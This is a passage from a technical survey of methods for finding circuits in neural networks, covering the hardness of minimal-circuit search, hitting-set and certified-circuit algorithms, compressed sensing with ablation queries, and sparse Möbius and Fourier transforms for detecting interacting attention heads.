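| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Check that ablating any k neurons from a given set changes nothing | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
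| Count the circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

NP-complete problems are NP-hard, but a proposed solution is quick to check. Checking a circuit on one input takes a single run. If the circuit has to match the model on every input, checking is also hard, so that version belongs to the harder class Σ₂ᵖ. The labels coNP and #P refer to the difficulty of ruling out counterexamples and of counting, respectively. Finding a small set of neurons for activation patching is also NP-complete for a given set of inputs. The problem in the second row is open because a network's behaviour need not be monotone. If it is monotone, deleting components one by one solves the problem for one input.

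Adolfi and colleagues prove that small circuits are hard to find by translating a graph problem into a circuit search. A clique is a set of points in a graph that are all connected to each other, and finding a clique of k points is NP-hard. They build a network with one neuron for each point and one for each edge. An edge neuron fires only if the neurons for both its end points are intact, and the output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons fire, which is the number of edges in a clique of k points. For k = 4, a clique gives a circuit of 12 neurons: four points, six edges, the input and the output. Six edges that share no points also give a subset-minimal circuit, but it has 20 neurons, so finding a circuit of 12 neurons means finding a clique.

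All the connections in this network are positive, so the behaviour is monotone. One-by-one deletion would quickly find some subset-minimal circuit, but that circuit could easily be one of the larger ones. The network has only four layers, but Adolfi and colleagues show that finding a smallest circuit stays hard for shallow networks and small circuits, in the sense that no algorithm is likely to take time f(k) · n^c, where k is the size of the circuit, n is the size of the network, and c is a constant.

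Finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. The proofs rule out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, and fast algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of it. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally be wrong or slow. They leave open whether a fast algorithm could always stay within, say, twice the minimum.

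One positive result concerns backup. If the set being checked for robustness on a given input has only 20 neurons, a computer can go through all of its roughly one million subsets, however large the rest of the network is.

Hardness proofs describe the worst case, so the problem might be easier for trained networks. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. They point to an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues proposed in 2023, which goes through the components one at a time and removes each one if the effect is small enough. It is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which would explain why published circuits often contain superfluous parts.

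### Which results depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Under the hypothesis, 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic problem, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables and some constant c > 0. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running-time exponent grows more slowly than n.

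None of the circuit or group-testing bounds assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The group-testing bounds come from counting possible answers and make no assumption about computing time. The NP-hardness results assume only P ≠ NP, which remains open. The results for small circuits assume FPT ≠ W[1], which implies, for example, that no algorithm finds cliques of k points in time f(k) · n^c. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], so its refutation removes one argument for that assumption. But as Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true.

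The new algorithms do not make circuit searches faster in practice either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. Fortnow adds that the speedup does not apply to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables.

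### The smallest circuit as a hitting set

Good solvers make some NP-hard problems manageable in practice. Hadad and colleagues turn the search for the smallest circuit into a standard problem of this kind, the minimum hitting set problem. Given a list of sets, a hitting set contains at least one member of each, and a minimum hitting set is the smallest set that does.

The list consists of blocking sets, which for a monotone behaviour are the sets whose ablation breaks it. Those that contain no other blocking set are the hidden groups of hypergraph learning. Every circuit must contain a member of every blocking set, since otherwise ablating everything outside the circuit would ablate a whole blocking set. Conversely, every set that hits all the blocking sets is a circuit, because otherwise the components outside it would form a blocking set that it does not hit. The smallest circuit is therefore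 a minimum hitting set of the blocking sets.

In the example where either A alone or B, C and D together are enough, the blocking sets are {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D} and every set that contains one of them.

| Intact | Hits {A, B} | Hits {A, C} | Hits {A, D} | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | occurs |
| B, C, D | yes | yes | yes | occurs |
| B, C | yes | yes | no | fails |

{A} and {B, C, D} both hit all three pairs, and {A} is the minimum hitting set. The duality also holds in reverse, so the smallest blocking sets are the minimum hitting sets of all the circuits. A set that hits both {A} and {B, C, D} must contain A and at least one of B, C and D, so the smallest such sets are the three pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}.

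The algorithm of Hadad and colleagues looks for small blocking sets first. On the example it proceeds as follows:

1. It ablates each component alone. The behaviour survives all four queries, so there is no blocking set yet, and the minimum hitting set is empty.
2. It tests the empty circuit by ablating everything. The behaviour fails.
3. It ablates each of the six pairs and finds the three blocking sets. Their minimum hitting set is {A}.
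4. It ablates everything except A. The behaviour survives, which proves that {A} is the smallest circuit.

This takes 12 queries. One-by-one deletion takes four, but it returns {B, C, D} if it tries deleting A first. Stopping early still gives a lower bound on circuit size. Every circuit must contain at least one component from each blocking set found so far, so no circuit can be smaller than the minimum hitting set of those blocking sets. If deletion has found a circuit the same size as this hitting set, no smaller one exists.

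### Certified circuits

The duality requires a monotone behaviour. Hadad and colleagues obtain one, under certain conditions, by making the test for a circuit stricter. They use a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs, whereas ordinary searches test circuits on a sample of inputs. They join the circuit and the full model into one network and use the verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

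One certificate covers a range of inputs. It guarantees that, with the rest of the network fixed at zero, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the full model's on every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel. Another covers a range of replacement values for the rest of the network. It guarantees that the circuit's output on the given image stays within the tolerance when the rest of the network is given any activations that these altered images produce.

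Requiring both at once makes the test monotone under two conditions. The replacement values must come from a range of images at least as wide as the range of inputs, and any mixture of activations from different images in that range must also be possible for a single image. Adding a component to the circuit then only narrows the set of cases the verifier has to check, because the component's natural value was already one of the possible replacements. The second condition is demanding, and even two neurons that copy the same pixel violate it, because a mixture could give them different values.

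They tested the method on four small image networks. For the certificate over inputs, one-by-one deletion gave these average results:

| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampled test | Sampled circuits that proved robust | Circuit size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
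| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The sampled searches took less than a second, but most of their circuits failed somewhere within the range. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, and all of them are robust because the search removes a component only when the verifier confirms that the circuit stays robust without it. Certifying against replacement values could be less informative. On CIFAR-10, with a stricter tolerance, it took 90 minutes and left about 66 of the 72 filters in the circuit.

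Hadad and colleagues ran the hitting-set algorithm only on the digit network, for 50 images and blocking sets of up to three neurons, and required both certificates. In some runs the hitting set passed the test, which makes it a smallest circuit if the test is monotone. In others, deletion had already found a circuit whose size matched the lower bound. Halving was the fastest of the three methods but left larger circuits.

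The digit network has 10,479 parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B has more than 700,000 times as many. Testing every set of up to three components takes 6,579 certifications for 34 neurons and 179 million for 1,024 heads. Each certification takes far more computation than a forward pass. Current verifiers can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but transformers are still very hard to verify.

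## Proofs about numerical measurements: compressed sensing

The searches described so far reduce each query to a yes or a no, which discards most of the information in the score. Compressed sensing uses the numerical score. Each query ablates a random subset of the components and records how far the score drops. A computer then looks for a short list of components that accounts for all the drops.

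Suppose the model has N components and x_j is the effect of component j. If effects simply add up, ablating a set lowers the score by the sum of its members' effects, so M queries give M equations:

y = Ax + w.

Here y lists the measured drops and x lists the unknown effects. Row i of the matrix A has a 1 for every component that query i ablates and a 0 for every component that it leaves intact. The last term, w, is the difference between each measured drop and the sum of the ablated components' effects.

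Solving for N unknown effects normally takes N equations. Compressed sensing can use far fewer if only k of the effects are nonzero, but the queries must combine components. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, points out that fewer than N single ablations leave at least one component unmeasured, and in the worst case that component accounts for the whole effect.

### A recovery by hand

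Take six heads and four queries, with each head ablated in exactly two of the queries:

| Query | Heads ablated | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 0 |

Four equations cannot determine six unknowns, so many lists of effects fit these drops. One has 0.4 for head 1 and 0.1 for head 2. Another has 0.5 for head 1, −0.1 for head 5 and 0.1 for head 6. Compressed sensing chooses the list with the smallest total size, which is the sum of the effects with their minus signs removed. The first list has a total size of 0.5 and the second 0.7.

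No other list that fits the drops has as small a total size as the first. Every head appears in two queries, so the four drops add up to twice the sum of the effects. The drops total 1, so the effects sum to 0.5 in every list that fits, and the total size exceeds 0.5 if any effect is negative. The smallest list therefore has no negative effects, and because the drop for query 4 is 0, heads 3, 5 and 6 must all have zero effect. Adding queries 2 and 3 then gives x₁ + x₂ + 2x₄ = 0.5, and query 1 gives x₁ + x₂ = 0.5, so head 4 also has zero effect. Head 1 must then have an effect of 0.4 and head 2 an effect of 0.1.

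Minimising the total size of the effects is a convex problem, which a computer can solve quickly even with many unknowns. Looking instead for the list with the fewest non-zero effects can mean trying one subset of components after another.

Real measurements contain errors, so an exact fit is undesirable. The Lasso, a standard regression method, trades the quality of the fit against the total size. It minimises

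(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − (Ax)ᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|,

where λ sets the price of a non-zero effect. On the table above, λ = 0.01 gives 0.387 for head 1, 0.087 for head 2 and exactly zero for the other four. The price shrinks the true effects a little. With λ = 0.1, head 2 disappears and head 1 falls to 0.25, and from λ = 0.225 upwards every effect is zero. Bair and colleagues use 0.01 in their searches and report that higher values can wipe out all the coefficients. They fit the accuracy itself instead of the drop, so their important heads are those with the most negative coefficients.

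### Conditions for reliable recovery

The four queries do not always reveal which heads have an effect. If heads 1 and 6 each had an effect of 0.4, every query would show a drop of 0.4. The same effects in heads 2 and 5, or in heads 3 and 4, would produce the same four drops. This ambiguity comes from the choice of queries, so no algorithm could resolve it from their results.

The restricted isometry property rules out such collisions. Write ‖x‖² for the sum of the squared entries of x. A matrix has the property of order k, with constant δ between 0 and 1, if

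(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖²/M ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every x with at most k non-zero entries. In other words, the measurements roughly preserve the size of every sparse list of effects.

Recovering k effects requires the property for lists with 2k non-zero entries, because two lists with k non-zero entries each can differ in 2k places. The left-hand inequality then guarantees that different lists produce different drops. In the example, the difference between "heads 1 and 6" and "heads 2 and 5" has four non-zero entries, and multiplying it by the matrix gives all zeros, so the matrix does not have the property of order 4.

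Tyagi and Vybiral (2018), in *Learning general sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions*, quote the standard guarantee. If the constant of order 2k is below √2 − 1, about 0.41, then minimising the total size among all lists that fit to within the noise gives an estimate whose error is at most

C₁ · (total size of all but the k largest effects)/√k + C₂ · (typical error of one query),

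with fixed constants C₁ and C₂. Recovery is stable in the sense that small errors in the measurements cause only proportionally small errors in the result.

The first term can be large even when each of the small effects is negligible. Suppose five heads matter and the other 1,019 each have an effect of 0.001, too small to detect alone. These small effects add up to about 1, and the bound allows an error of 0.46 times C₁, which could be as large as an important effect. The second term does not shrink as the number of queries grows. Tyagi and Vybiral reduce it by repeating each query and averaging the results, which for a language model means using more prompts.

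Random matrices have the property with high probability. If each entry of A is randomly +1 or −1, on the order of k log(N/k) queries are enough. Using natural logarithms, k log(N/k) is 27 for 5 heads among 1,024 and 38 for 5 among 10,240. The number of queries that suffices is a constant times these figures. *Compressed Sensing Beyond the IID and Static Domains* (2018) gives a version of the theorem in which the constant depends on how the random entries are distributed and the number of queries grows as 1/δ², so halving δ takes four times as many. Neither theorem gives a value for the constant, so the formula describes how the number of queries grows but can't be used to calculate how many are needed.

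The theorem needs a matrix of random +1s and −1s, but an ablation matrix contains only zeros and ones because a head is either ablated or not. Tyagi and Vybiral solve this with two queries per row. The first ablates a random half of the components and the second ablates the other half. Subtracting one drop from the other gives each effect a random sign, so the theorem applies as long as the model still behaves additively with half of its components missing.

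Even under good conditions, the Lasso can select components that have no effect. Foucart, Tadmor and Zhong (2020) prove in *On the Sparsity of LASSO Minimizers in Sparse Data Recovery* that, when errors are negligible, it returns fewer than 4k non-zero effects at δ = 0.4 and fewer than 11k at δ = 0.7. With five important heads, these bounds allow up to 19 and 54 candidates respectively. Ablating each candidate alone would rule out the extras with few additional measurements.

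### What the additive model leaves out

The guarantees all concern the equation y = Ax + w, where the noise w is small. Bair and colleagues explicitly make the corresponding assumptions that few heads matter and that ablating several has roughly the sum of their separate effects. Any interaction between heads counts as part of w.

The entire effect of a backup pair is an interaction, which the additive model has no term for. Erramilli, like Gong and colleagues, proves that gradients and single-component measurements cannot reveal such an interaction when neither component has a first-order effect. More of these measurements would only give more precise estimates of first-order effects that are zero.

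Queries that ablate random subsets do sometimes remove both members, so they do register the interaction. The additive fit then has to spread it over the two heads. Call the share of components that each query ablates its density. After many queries, the coefficient of a head settles at the average effect of ablating it, taken over the random states of its partner. One can work this out for the toy pairs, with a constant term in the fit:

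| Pair | True single effects | Fitted, density 5% | Fitted, density 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 and 0 | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Jointly necessary | 1 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Independent, half a point each | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

At low density, the backup pair almost vanishes. At 50% density, it stands out as clearly as any other important pair, but the coefficients are the same for all three mechanisms. An additive search with dense queries could therefore find backup heads without revealing that they are backups or which heads they back up.

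### How far to push the activations

Erramilli also asks when an additive equation is justified in the first place. The answer comes from a Taylor expansion, in which the size of the intervention can vary. Instead of replacing activations completely, a query moves those of the selected components by a fraction ε of some fixed change u. Dividing the resulting change in the score f by ε puts small and large interventions on the same scale:

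[f(h + εu) − f(h)]/ε = ∇f(h)·u + (ε/2) uᵀHu.

Here h is the undisturbed activation, ∇f(h) is the gradient there, and H is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between h and h + εu. The first term on the right is a sum of attribution-patching estimates, one for each selected component, so it has the form Ax. Everything else belongs to w. After averaging over prompts and allowing for measurement error, the bound is

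|w| ≤ (L/2) ε ‖u‖² + τ/ε + ν.

The first term comes from the score's curvature, which is at most L. This term includes the interactions, since uᵀHu contains a product for every pair of components that move together. The second term comes from errors in the numerator, such as random variation that does not cancel between the disturbed and undisturbed runs. Dividing by a small ε magnifies these errors. The third term, ν, is sampling error that remains after the division and does not grow as ε shrinks.

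An intervention can thus be too large or too small. Suppose L‖u‖² is 2 and τ is 0.01. The first two terms add up to 1.01 at ε = 1, 0.2 at ε = 0.1, and 1.01 again at ε = 0.01. Their sum is smallest at ε = √(2τ/(L‖u‖²)), which is 0.1 here. Full ablation fixes ε at 1, so it can't reduce the error from curvature by using a smaller ε.

In textbook compressed sensing, the noise does not depend on A. Here, a query that selects more components usually makes ‖u‖² larger, which raises the bound on that query's error. A matrix that would be ideal in the textbook setting may therefore produce the least accurate measurements.

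The bound requires a score with smooth derivatives, so it does not apply to accuracy, which jumps when an answer changes from right to wrong. Its constants are also unknown for real models. Erramilli varies the intervention size, the number of queries and the noise separately but does not estimate L or τ.

Some of the curvature error is easy to correct. If the gradient estimates rank the components correctly but are all 30% too low, a few full-size queries are enough to find the common factor. More generally, fitting r separate correction factors takes about r well-chosen queries. Erramilli recommends fitting such corrections on some queries, testing them on others, and adding interactions only if a clear error remains. The error will remain for a backup pair with zero gradients, because zero multiplied by any correction factor is still zero.

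### A column for every pair

Adding an unknown for the interaction between each pair of components fixes this. Each pair gets a new column in A, with a 1 in the row of every query that ablates both components and a 0 elsewhere, and the column's coefficient is the interaction. A backup pair, which the additive model could not express, then needs only one non-zero coefficient.

For 1,024 heads this makes 524,800 unknowns. The number of queries grows much more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of unknowns. With ten non-zero terms, k log(N/k) rises from 46 to 109. This formula omits a constant factor, which can add substantially to the number of queries. In Erramilli's test on an artificial system with four non-zero terms among 2,080, the formula gives 25 queries, but the search needed 64 to 72. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016.

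Tyagi and Vybiral prove a bound of order k log(N²/k) for pairs, using random signs. They obtain the signs by combining four queries. First divide the components into two groups. Then split the first group at random into P and P′ and the second into Q and Q′, and compute

E(P ∪ Q) − E(P′ ∪ Q) − E(P ∪ Q′) + E(P′ ∪ Q′).

Each component's individual effect appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Any interaction between two members of the same group cancels too. This leaves a sum of the interactions between groups, each with a random sign, and compressed sensing can recover the large ones.

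The procedure cannot detect a pair when both members are in the same group, so it has to run with several divisions. Ten are enough for 1,024 heads. If the heads are numbered from 0 to 1,023 in binary, each division can split them by one of the ten digits. Any two heads differ in at least one digit, so at least one division separates them. The full bound is of order k log(N²/k) log N. It assumes no interactions among three or more components, since these would not cancel. Each query also ablates about half of the model.

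For triples and larger groups, their bounds grow with k² instead of k. With ten interacting triples among 1,024 heads, the leading term is about 1,900 queries, again multiplied by an unknown constant. Their method finds the largest interacting groups first, sets aside their components, and then searches for smaller groups among the rest. It therefore assumes that no component belongs to both a triple and a pair, which is hard to justify for a neural network.

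### Good queries for single effects can be bad for pairs

The guarantee for pairs requires the restricted isometry property for the enlarged matrix, and the original matrix can have it when the enlarged one does not. Ablating one component at a time is the simplest case. It measures every single effect perfectly, but all the pair columns are zero. (Erramilli's own example has two components that every query ablates together. That design already fails for single effects, so it does not separate the two requirements.)

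The problem can also be less obvious. Take three heads, where heads 1 and 2 back each other up and head 3 does nothing:

| Heads ablated | Measured drop | Prediction from the additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 (not used in the fit) | 1 | 0.5 |

The first four queries determine any three single effects exactly. Here they give 0.5 for head 1, 0.5 for head 2 and −0.5 for head 3, as if ablating head 3 improved the model. This additive fit matches the measurements exactly, but it is wrong because the true effect is a single interaction between two heads. If the search included columns for pairs, a sparse search would correctly choose that interaction over three separate effects. But if the three separate effects were real, it would still choose a pair, and that interaction would not exist.

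The fifth query shows the mistake. Erramilli therefore suggests checking the enlarged matrix for nearly identical columns and testing the result on queries that combine the components in new ways. Success on more queries of the old kind would be little evidence that the result is correct, because a false pair can fit them as well as the true one.

A researcher who can compute gradients can also use Hessian-vector products, which measure how the gradient changes when the activations move in a chosen direction. If the direction moves a set of heads, a single product gives, for every head in the model, the sum of its pairwise curvatures with that set, whereas an ordinary query returns only one number. Sparse recovery can then work out the individual pairs from these sums. Because the curvatures are measured at the intact model, they predict a full ablation exactly if the response is quadratic,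 but they could miss a backup head that becomes active only when the head it backs up is almost fully ablated.

### How many components to ablate at once

A query can measure an interaction only if it ablates the whole group. If each head is ablated independently with probability 5%, a given pair is ablated together in 1 of 400 queries on average, and a given triple in 1 of 8,000. Over 200 queries, the chance of never testing a given pair is (1 − 1/400)^200, or 61%. Pair columns do not help, because the column of an untested pair contains only zeros.

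| Density | Heads ablated, of 1,024 | Chance that 200 queries miss a given pair | Chance that they miss a given triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 51 | 61% | 98% |
| 10% | 102 | 13% | 82% |
| 20% | 205 | 0.03% | 20% |
| 50% | 512 | practically zero | practically zero |

At a density of 5%, it takes about 1,200 queries to have a 95% chance of testing a given pair at least once, and about 24,000 for a given triple. Around 5,300 queries would leave, on average, one of the 523,776 pairs untested.

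A single failed test also does not identify the responsible pair. A query that ablates 51 heads contains 1,275 pairs, any of which could have caused the failure. Queries that leave the behaviour intact can rule out some of these pairs, but with 200 queries in total, about 770 of the harmless pairs would never be ablated together again. The logarithmic query count does not apply to masks this sparse, because it requires every pair column to have many ones and many zeros.

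Actual searches use densities in this range. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 200 queries, each ablating about 5% of the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-4B. They describe their additive fit as a heuristic for ranking heads and say that it does not assume the heads act independently. They also warn that 200 measurements for 1,152 coefficients cannot establish how many heads matter. For mathematics problems in Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues settled on 100 queries at a density of 2%, which gives any particular pair a 4% chance of being tested even once. Both designs suit a search for strong single effects, but failing to find backup pairs with them is not evidence that none exist.

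Denser queries would fix the coverage but damage the model more. Bair and colleagues tried densities of up to 10% and ended up with 1% to 5% on every task. They explain that ablating too many heads degrades the whole model, which hides the contribution of each head.

A few indispensable heads are enough to cause this. In Llama-3.1-8B, Bair and colleagues found two heads that each lowered mathematical accuracy by about 81 percentage points when ablated alone. A random query removes at least one of them 10% of the time at a density of 5%, 36% of the time at 20%, and 75% of the time at 50%. Accuracy in those queries can hardly fall further, so they provide almost no information about other heads. Leaving both heads intact in every query avoids this problem but misses any interaction that involves them.

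One could also ablate many heads partially. Erramilli notes that if the total size of the intervention stays fixed, a denser query only spreads it over more components. But partial ablation shrinks interactions more than single effects. If the response is quadratic, moving each head a tenth of the way to its ablated value leaves a tenth of the single effects but only a hundredth of the interactions. An interaction of 1 would then change the score by 0.01, too little to detect in an accuracy measured on 100 prompts.

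## Proofs about interactions of any order: sparse Möbius and Fourier transforms

Compressed sensing can find interacting groups if its matrix has a column for every possible group. Among 1,024 heads, that means about half a million columns for pairs and 9.3 trillion for groups of up to five, which is too many for a computer to search even if the model has to run only a few queries. Sparse transforms don't need these columns because they use ablated sets designed so that a computer can calculate the members of an interaction directly from the scores.

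### Two ways to write the same function

Let g(S) be the score when only the components in S are intact. The Möbius transform writes it as

g(S) = Σ a(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The coefficient a(T) counts only if every member of T is intact, so each term is an AND. The Fourier transform writes the same function as

g(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) c(T), summed over all sets T,

with coefficients

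c(T) = (1/2^n) Σ (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) g(S), summed over all sets S.

In the Fourier transform, every coefficient contributes to every measurement. It is added if an even number of the components in its group are intact and subtracted if the number is odd, so each term is the coefficient times a parity sign.

Take three components A, B and C that are jointly necessary, so that the score is 1 if all three are intact and 0 otherwise. In the Möbius basis this function has one non-zero coefficient, a({A, B, C}) = 1. For the Fourier basis, let α be −1 if A is intact and +1 if it is ablated, and define β and γ in the same way for B and C. The quantity (1 − α)/2 is then 1 when A is intact and 0 when it is ablated. Multiplying the three such factors gives

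g = ⅛ (1 − α − β − γ + αβ + αγ + βγ − αβγ).

With everything intact, all eight terms contribute +⅛, so the score is 1. With only C ablated, four terms are positive and four negative, so the score is 0.

A jointly necessary group of ten has one non-zero Möbius coefficient over intact components, but 1,024 Fourier coefficients of size 1/1,024. A parity group, where the score depends only on whether the number of intact members is odd, has one non-zero Fourier coefficient besides the constant, but a non-zero Möbius coefficient for every non-empty subset.

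The Fourier basis is convenient because jointly necessary groups and backup groups are equally sparse in it. Rewriting a function in terms of ablated instead of intact components only reverses the signs of the odd-order Fourier coefficients, whereas it can turn one Möbius coefficient into 1,023.

### The Sparse Möbius Transform

Kang and colleagues, who measured how sparse three small models are, also give an algorithm for finding the non-zero Möbius coefficients. It mixes coefficients together deliberately and then separates them. Their example is a model that scores the sentiment of the review "Her acting never fails to impress", with words in place of components. Suppose that only four coefficients are non-zero, with these simplified values:

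| Words | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| never | −1 |
| fails | −1 |
| never, fails | +3 |
| never, fails, impress | +1 |

Computing the full transform would take all 64 possible queries. The algorithm instead varies two words at a time and keeps the other four in place, which takes four queries. Applying the Möbius transform to those four scores gives four readings, each the sum of all the coefficients that agree on the two varied words. The coefficients that share a reading form a bin.

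| Varied words | Bin | Coefficients in the bin | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| never, fails | neither | none | 0 |
| | never only | never | −1 |
| | fails only | fails | −1 |
| | both | never + fails; never + fails + impress | 4 |
| to, impress | neither | never; fails; never + fails | 1 |
| | to only | none | 0 |
| | impress only | never + fails + impress | 1 |
| | both | none | 0 |

Three of the eight bins hold a single coefficient. To recognise them, the algorithm repeats the queries with one more word masked throughout, which removes every coefficient that contains that word. In the "impress only" bin, masking "never", "fails" or "impress" changes the reading from 1 to 0, while masking any other word leaves it at 1. The bin therefore holds one coefficient, which contains exactly those three words. In the bin that reads 4, masking "impress" gives 3. A single coefficient would have either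 vanished or stayed the same, so this bin must hold more than one.

The algorithm now subtracts the known coefficient from the mixed bin, a step called peeling. That leaves 3, which the masked readings identify as the coefficient of "never" and "fails". In larger problems, each subtraction can leave a single coefficient in another bin, which the algorithm can then identify and subtract in turn.

Kang and colleagues count 56 queries for the example with six extra masks, though 29 of these queries are distinct. The saving over 64 queries is small, but it grows quickly with the number of inputs. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs and 100 non-zero coefficients, the algorithm recovered the function perfectly from roughly 100,000 of the 2^1000 possible queries.

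If an interaction has at most t members, group testing can find them with fewer masks. Masking a set of components removes the interaction's coefficient exactly when the set contains at least one member, so each mask is a classical group test with the members as the infected soldiers. About t log n masks are enough, compared with n when components are masked one at a time. For an interaction of five heads among 1,024, the COMP design described earlier needs 189 masks instead of 1,024.

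### What the two theorems assume

Kang and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers every coefficient exactly, and that its probability of failure shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of non-zero coefficients. There are two versions.

| | Any order | At most t members |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the K coefficients | random among all 2^n sets | random among sets of up to t components |
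| Largest K | order 2^(n/3) | any fixed power of n |
| Largest t | no limit | order n^0.409 |
| Queries | order Kn | order Kt log n |
| Computing time | order Kn² | K times a power of n |
| Noise allowed | none | yes, if all coefficients have the same size |

Both results are asymptotic. To illustrate the query counts, suppose there are 100 coefficients and three subsamplings with 128 bins each. Masking heads one at a time would take 3 × 128 × 1,025, or about 394,000 queries. Using 189 group-testing masks instead would reduce this to about 73,000, which is about a seventh of the queries needed to test all pairs, and the method also covers groups of up to five heads.

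The first theorem is of little use for neural networks. A set drawn at random from all subsets of 1,024 heads has about 512 members, and nobody expects the important interactions to be that large. The second theorem concerns small groups, but it requires much heavier ablation. If the queries varied only seven heads, nearly every pair would avoid all seven and land in the same bin. To spread the pairs evenly, the queries have to vary seven sets of heads instead, each containing about 29% of the heads, so that about half of all pairs have at least one member in any given set. Ablating arbitrary combinations of these sets switches off about two-thirds of the heads on average.

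The theorems for the noiseless case also assume that the coefficients come from a continuous distribution, so that exact cancellations have probability zero. A perfect backup pair violates this assumption. Over intact components, it has coefficients of +1 for A, +1 for B and −1 for the two together. If a subsampling varies neither A nor B, all three coefficients fall into one bin and sum to 1. Masking either A or B alone leaves the sum at 1, so the algorithm identifies the bin's content as a constant that involves no components. Another subsampling may separate the three coefficients, but the proof does not cover perfect backup pairs.

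The theorem allows only for a fixed amount of noise in each reading, whereas in a real experiment every query is noisy. A reading can combine all the scores in its subsampling, with plus and minus signs. If there are 128 scores, each with a standard error of 0.05, the reading's standard error can reach 0.57. Since the number of bins has to grow with K, the queries must become more precise as the function becomes more complicated. Kang and colleagues simulated the noisy case with 500 inputs and used 1,000 group-testing masks, twice as many as it would take to mask each input individually.

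A function may be easy to approximate without having a sparse Möbius transform. A backup group of ten components scores 1 in all but one of its 1,024 states, so the constant 1 is an excellent approximation. But its Möbius transform over intact components has a coefficient of +1 or −1 for each of the 1,023 non-empty subsets. Keeping only the ten first-order coefficients would predict a score of 10 for the intact model instead of 1. Kang and colleagues point out that dropping the higher-order terms gives the best lower-order approximation for orthogonal transforms such as Fourier, but not for Möbius.

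### Why SPEX uses the Fourier basis

The follow-up paper, *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), reports that the first algorithm fails in practice because the Möbius transform amplifies noise. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) therefore looks for Fourier coefficients.

A Möbius coefficient of order t adds and subtracts 2^t particular scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is 2^(t/2) times that of one score. For five components and a standard error of 0.05 per score, that is 0.28. A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the queries, so with 1,000 random queries the same measurement error falls to about 0.0016. A jointly necessary group of five has a Möbius coefficient of 1 but Fourier coefficients of only 1/32, or about 0.03. The Fourier coefficients are still about 20 times their error, while the Möbius coefficient is less than four times its error, because the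 Fourier estimate uses all 1,000 scores instead of 32.

Converting Fourier coefficients to AND terms brings back some of the error amplification. Computing a Möbius coefficient of order t involves multiplying by 2^t, so an error of 0.01 in a fifth-order Fourier coefficient becomes 0.32.

SPEX follows the same plan of mixing, decoding and subtracting. For each of three subsamplings, it draws eight random sets, each containing about half of the inputs, and combines them in all 256 possible ways. For each combination, it keeps the inputs that appear in an odd number of the chosen sets and masks the rest. A coefficient's bin depends on whether each of the eight sets contains an odd or even number of the coefficient's inputs. Nearly every query masks about half of the inputs.

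To identify the coefficient in a bin, SPEX repeats the queries after reversing certain inputs, restoring those that were masked and masking those that were intact. Reversing a set of inputs flips the sign of every coefficient whose group contains an odd number of those inputs. The pattern of sign flips across several sets is the coefficient's signature.

Suppose there are seven inputs, numbered 1 to 7, and three sets: {1, 3, 5, 7}, {2, 3, 6, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}. Each set contains the inputs whose binary number has a 1 at a given position, counting from the right. The coefficient of input 6, which is 110 in binary, flips for the second and third sets only, and every other single input has its own pattern. But the pair {3, 5} has the same pattern as input 6, because the second and third sets each contain one of its members and the first contains both. The three sets can therefore distinguish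 single inputs from each other, but not from pairs.

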